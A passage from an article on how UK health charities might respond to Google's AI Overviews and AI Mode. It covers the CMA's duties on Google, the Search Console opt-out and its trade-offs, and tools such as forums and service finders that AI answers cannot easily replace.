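The data duty could help charities even if they never opt out. Google must mark visits that come from its AI features, so that websites can distinguish them in their own analytics. A charity could then see how many people who arrived from an AI answer tapped the helpline number or joined the forum. The CMA preferred marking visits to asking Google for a measure of quality, because publishers would trust their own judgement more.

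On 1 December, two days before the deadline, Search Engine Roundtable listed a story about click, query and impression-share data for AI features in Search Console. This suggests that the data missing in August would become available.

The duty to credit sources is looser. Google must take "reasonable steps" to attribute content clearly and accurately and to give readers a clear way to reach it, but it may also consider design and the variety of sources. Many publishers wanted a stricter rule, such as one requiring "prominent" attribution. The CMA refused to prescribe a design, partly because that could make it harder for Google to improve its search pages. Blood Cancer UK, whose main link sat far below a summary based largely on its website, would struggle to prove a breach.

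The rule also doesn't give charities a right to have wrong answers corrected. Several publishers asked for a complaints process for content that Google misattributes. The CMA decided that this would be too onerous for a company that indexes several billion websites, and pointed to Google's existing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also dropped a proposal that Google publish accuracy figures, because it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services. Google must instead explain how it ensures and measures accuracy, and how publishers can flag wrong attribution. That may be enough for a newspaper worried about its name appearing beside a misquotation, but it does little for a patient who has read wrong advice about food and pancreatic cancer, which is why charities have asked ministers for separate rules on health.

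### How the opt-out works

A setting in Google Search Console lets a site owner include the site in AI features, exclude it, or have one part of the site follow the setting of the part above it, according to Google's *Search generative AI control*. Excluding a site removes its links from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, and stops Google from using its pages to write those answers. Exclusion generally takes a few days.

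Every site is opted in to Google's AI answers by default. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* argues that small organisations are the least likely to use the toggle, because they have nobody to follow Google's announcements. Many charities fit that description, and some will have stayed in without ever deciding to.

The setting does not affect training. A charity that also wants to keep its pages out of future models has to use Google-Extended, an instruction in the file that sets what Google's crawler may use. Even then, Google need not remove what its models have already learned, and it may use the charity's pages if they appear in a public dataset whose makers obtained them legally. So after a charity has opted out, an Overview could still repeat something a model learned from the charity's website without linking to it.

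According to Google's help page, site owners can register a folder or subdomain in Search Console as a separate property and give it its own setting, although PPC Land describes the control as all or nothing for a whole domain. A charity that keeps its disease pages in one folder can therefore withdraw them and leave its news and campaigns in. This is harder if the disease pages are scattered around the website, and the March 2027 change matters more for charities in that position.

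Google resisted page-level control. It told the CMA that it would have to keep re-crawling pages, at a cost to publishers as well as itself, and that withdrawing single pages was not guaranteed to fix systematic errors. The CMA had seen no evidence of extra crawling, and expected page-level control to help websites that can safely withdraw some pages but not others.

Page-level control would also let a charity run a proper test. A charity with 60 disease pages could exclude 30 at random from AI answers for three months and compare their clicks with those of the other 30. A core update or a fall in public interest should affect both halves about equally, which would avoid the main weakness of the year-on-year figures in the Press Gazette article. Pages about separate diseases would work best, because Google might otherwise cite an included page in place of an excluded one and blur the result.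 Small charities may have too few clicks to detect anything but a large effect, though several could pool their pages.

### Should a health charity leave?

If a charity opts out, the results page still shows an AI answer about the same disease above the charity's link, but the answer credits other sites. Google warns on its help page that other sites' content will still be available and "may appear similar to yours". Agarwal and Sen's experiment hid the whole Overview, so the 39.8% loss they found is a poor guide to what a charity would gain by opting out.

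Whether a charity gains clicks by opting out depends on the share it already gets from AI features. The one measured opt-out described earlier was at a site that got an estimated 21% of its clicks from them. At that share, a charity with 1,000 clicks a month from Google would lose 210, and clicks on its ordinary links would have to rise 27%, from 790 to 1,000, to make up the loss. In Agarwal and Sen's data, links inside Overviews supplied about 8% of clicks. At that rate the charity would lose 80 clicks, and its other links would need to gain only 9%.

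Some of those clicks would return even if the answer stayed the same, because a reader who can't click on the charity's name in the summary may scroll down to it. Seer's figures give reason to doubt that the rest would, since brands that an Overview didn't cite got less than half as many clicks per impression as those it did. The citation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the figures don't suggest that a charity could opt out without losing clicks.

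AI Mode makes opting out riskier, because someone who asks it about myeloma may never see a charity that has opted out. Google says that more than a billion people use AI Mode each month. As Google merges AI Mode with Overviews, the part of Search where these charities can still appear will probably shrink.

Ordinary search features can also appear inside AI answers. NewzDash, a company that tracks news in search results, looked at UK results that had a "Top Stories" panel and found the panel inside an Overview in about 17% of them, according to Search Engine Journal. NewzDash's founder expects sites that opt out to lose their places in those panels, though Google has not confirmed this. Losing them would matter more to a charity that is often in the news than to one that mainly publishes pages about a disease.

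#### What happens to the answer

A newspaper that opts out of Overviews mostly risks its own traffic, but a health charity also has to consider the people who will read answers that don't draw on its information. If a UK charity opted out, it would leave more room for the commercial publishers that Overviews already favour. British readers could then get more American drug names and test ranges.

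Suppose 10,000 people a month read an Overview that cites a charity, and opting out brings the charity 100 extra visits. If the new answer misleads two more readers in every 100, the charity gains those visits but 200 more people are misinformed. If the answer stays just as accurate, the charity gains the visits without more people being misled. These numbers are invented, but a charity could measure the change in accuracy by saving Google's answers to a set of questions before and after it opts out.

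Opting out could have little effect on an Overview's accuracy, since Agnoli and colleagues found that accuracy had little to do with citations. But that finding also undermines the case for staying, since it implies that a charity's presence does little to keep the answer right. Opting out is likely to have the largest effect for rare diseases, where few other sites can replace the charity's information. Google might then show no Overview, which would send more readers to the charity, or it might write a worse one.

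I expect most health charities will do best if they keep their main disease pages available for AI answers for now and test the opt-out on a small section. I would change this advice if tests showed that the answers were just as good without those pages, or if a charity found it was getting almost no clicks from AI features.

#### Bargaining and payment

A single charity that opts out gives Google little reason to change. Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London argue that forcing Google to offer an opt-out would neither protect publishers' businesses nor give them a meaningful choice. In their response to the CMA, they proposed compulsory licensing instead. They pointed to an EU copyright law that let publishers refuse the use of their work or charge for it, and said that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined that law. Rahul Jain of Noble argues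 that opting out will hurt most publishers more than it helps, though his company sells services that get brands into AI answers.

The CMA expects the controls to strengthen publishers' bargaining position, but it has put off any decision on payment. Some publishers asked it to speed up its work on fair terms. It replied that it would monitor whether they could secure fair payment and would bring forward further measures "if needed".

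A charity may want its helpline number shown more than it wants payment. The CMA's notes allow Google to negotiate with a publisher over its use of the controls, so a charity could in principle agree not to opt out if Google displayed the number prominently in answers about its disease. A single charity has little bargaining power because Google can use the NHS or Healthline instead. A group that included most of the good UK sources on one disease would have more, but its members would have to be willing to opt out and let the answers get worse if Google refused.

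#### Who has opted out

There is no public count of the charities that have used the control. Google's compliance reports must include how many publishers use it, PPC Land reported, and the CMA expects to make Google publish a summary. The regulator also plans to look at take-up among different types of publisher, which could show whether charities are using the control.

The only measured result still comes from the one site with the 21% estimate, and it may not apply to a charity. NewzDash has said it plans to test the effect of opting out, but its customers are news publishers. Search Engine Journal concluded in August that the numbers needed to decide "don't exist yet". Click data from Google will help a charity work out how many clicks it would lose by opting out, but only a test can show how many it would regain.

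### Pages that an answer can't replace

A charity can also publish things that people can use only on its website. The best evidence for this approach comes from Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which the clicks lost to Overviews came from informational searches. A charity is therefore likely to keep more of the visitors who come to do something than of those who come to look up a fact.

Calculators look promising because they need details about the reader. An Overview can list the risk factors for a disease, but it does not normally have the reader's age or smoking history. AI Mode is a more serious competitor, since the reader can supply those details in a follow-up question. Google has also expanded a feature that lets AI responses draw on a person's Gmail, photos and search history to nearly 200 countries, according to PPC Land. A simple calculator that combines three answers into a score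 may soon offer little that Google's AI does not. One that a charity has tested with patients, and that leads straight to a nurse, has a better chance of remaining distinctive.

There is little direct evidence that such tools keep their visitors. The rush to Cancer Research UK's screening checker after King Charles's message shows that publicity can bring people to a tool, but not how many would have chosen it over an AI answer.

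A service finder has a different advantage because its information is local and keeps changing. Someone looking for a bereavement group in Leeds needs to know whether it still meets on Tuesdays and has space. The nearest evidence is only a rough parallel from museums and theatres, where event pages held up better than guides.

The way a charity builds its finder affects whether AI systems can use it. Listings that load only after the visitor types in a postcode may be hard for an AI system to read, a problem Collins warned about. They are also harder to copy into an Overview, so people still have to visit the charity's website. But if the charity's aim is to fill places in support groups, it should want Google to read the listings, because the finder has served its purpose even when someone goes straight from an AI answer to the group in Leeds.

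The strongest evidence is for forums and personal stories, since Blood Cancer UK's forum and Reddit both grew. But Reddit lost most of its gain after AI Mode spread, which suggests that the protection may be temporary. Collins says that charities that mix clinical information with lived experience also do well in AI search, but he was describing how AI systems treat them, and people who read a personal story quoted in an Overview may not visit the charity's website.

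Platypus Digital advised Cancer Research UK to turn material of the kind found in patient forums into "well formatted, expert vetted Q&A pages" that AI systems could use. Expert checking would make the information safer, but the pages would lose part of what makes a forum worth visiting, which is that a reader can reply to a thread about, for example, coping with the week before a scan results appointment.

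Opting out is also easiest to justify for a forum. Members describe their illnesses to other patients, and many would be unhappy if Google summarised their posts for strangers. If the forum has its own folder or subdomain, the charity can exclude it and leave the medical pages in. The charity would lose any visitors who find the forum through AI answers, and the posts would still appear in ordinary search results unless it blocked them there too.

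Small charities won't be able to afford some of this. A cancer forum needs moderators who can respond when someone writes at night that they can't go on, and a service finder needs regular updates so that it doesn't send people to groups that have closed. A charity with one part-time web editor may do better to put its helpline number and the date of its next support meeting near the top of each disease page, where the readers who still come will see them.
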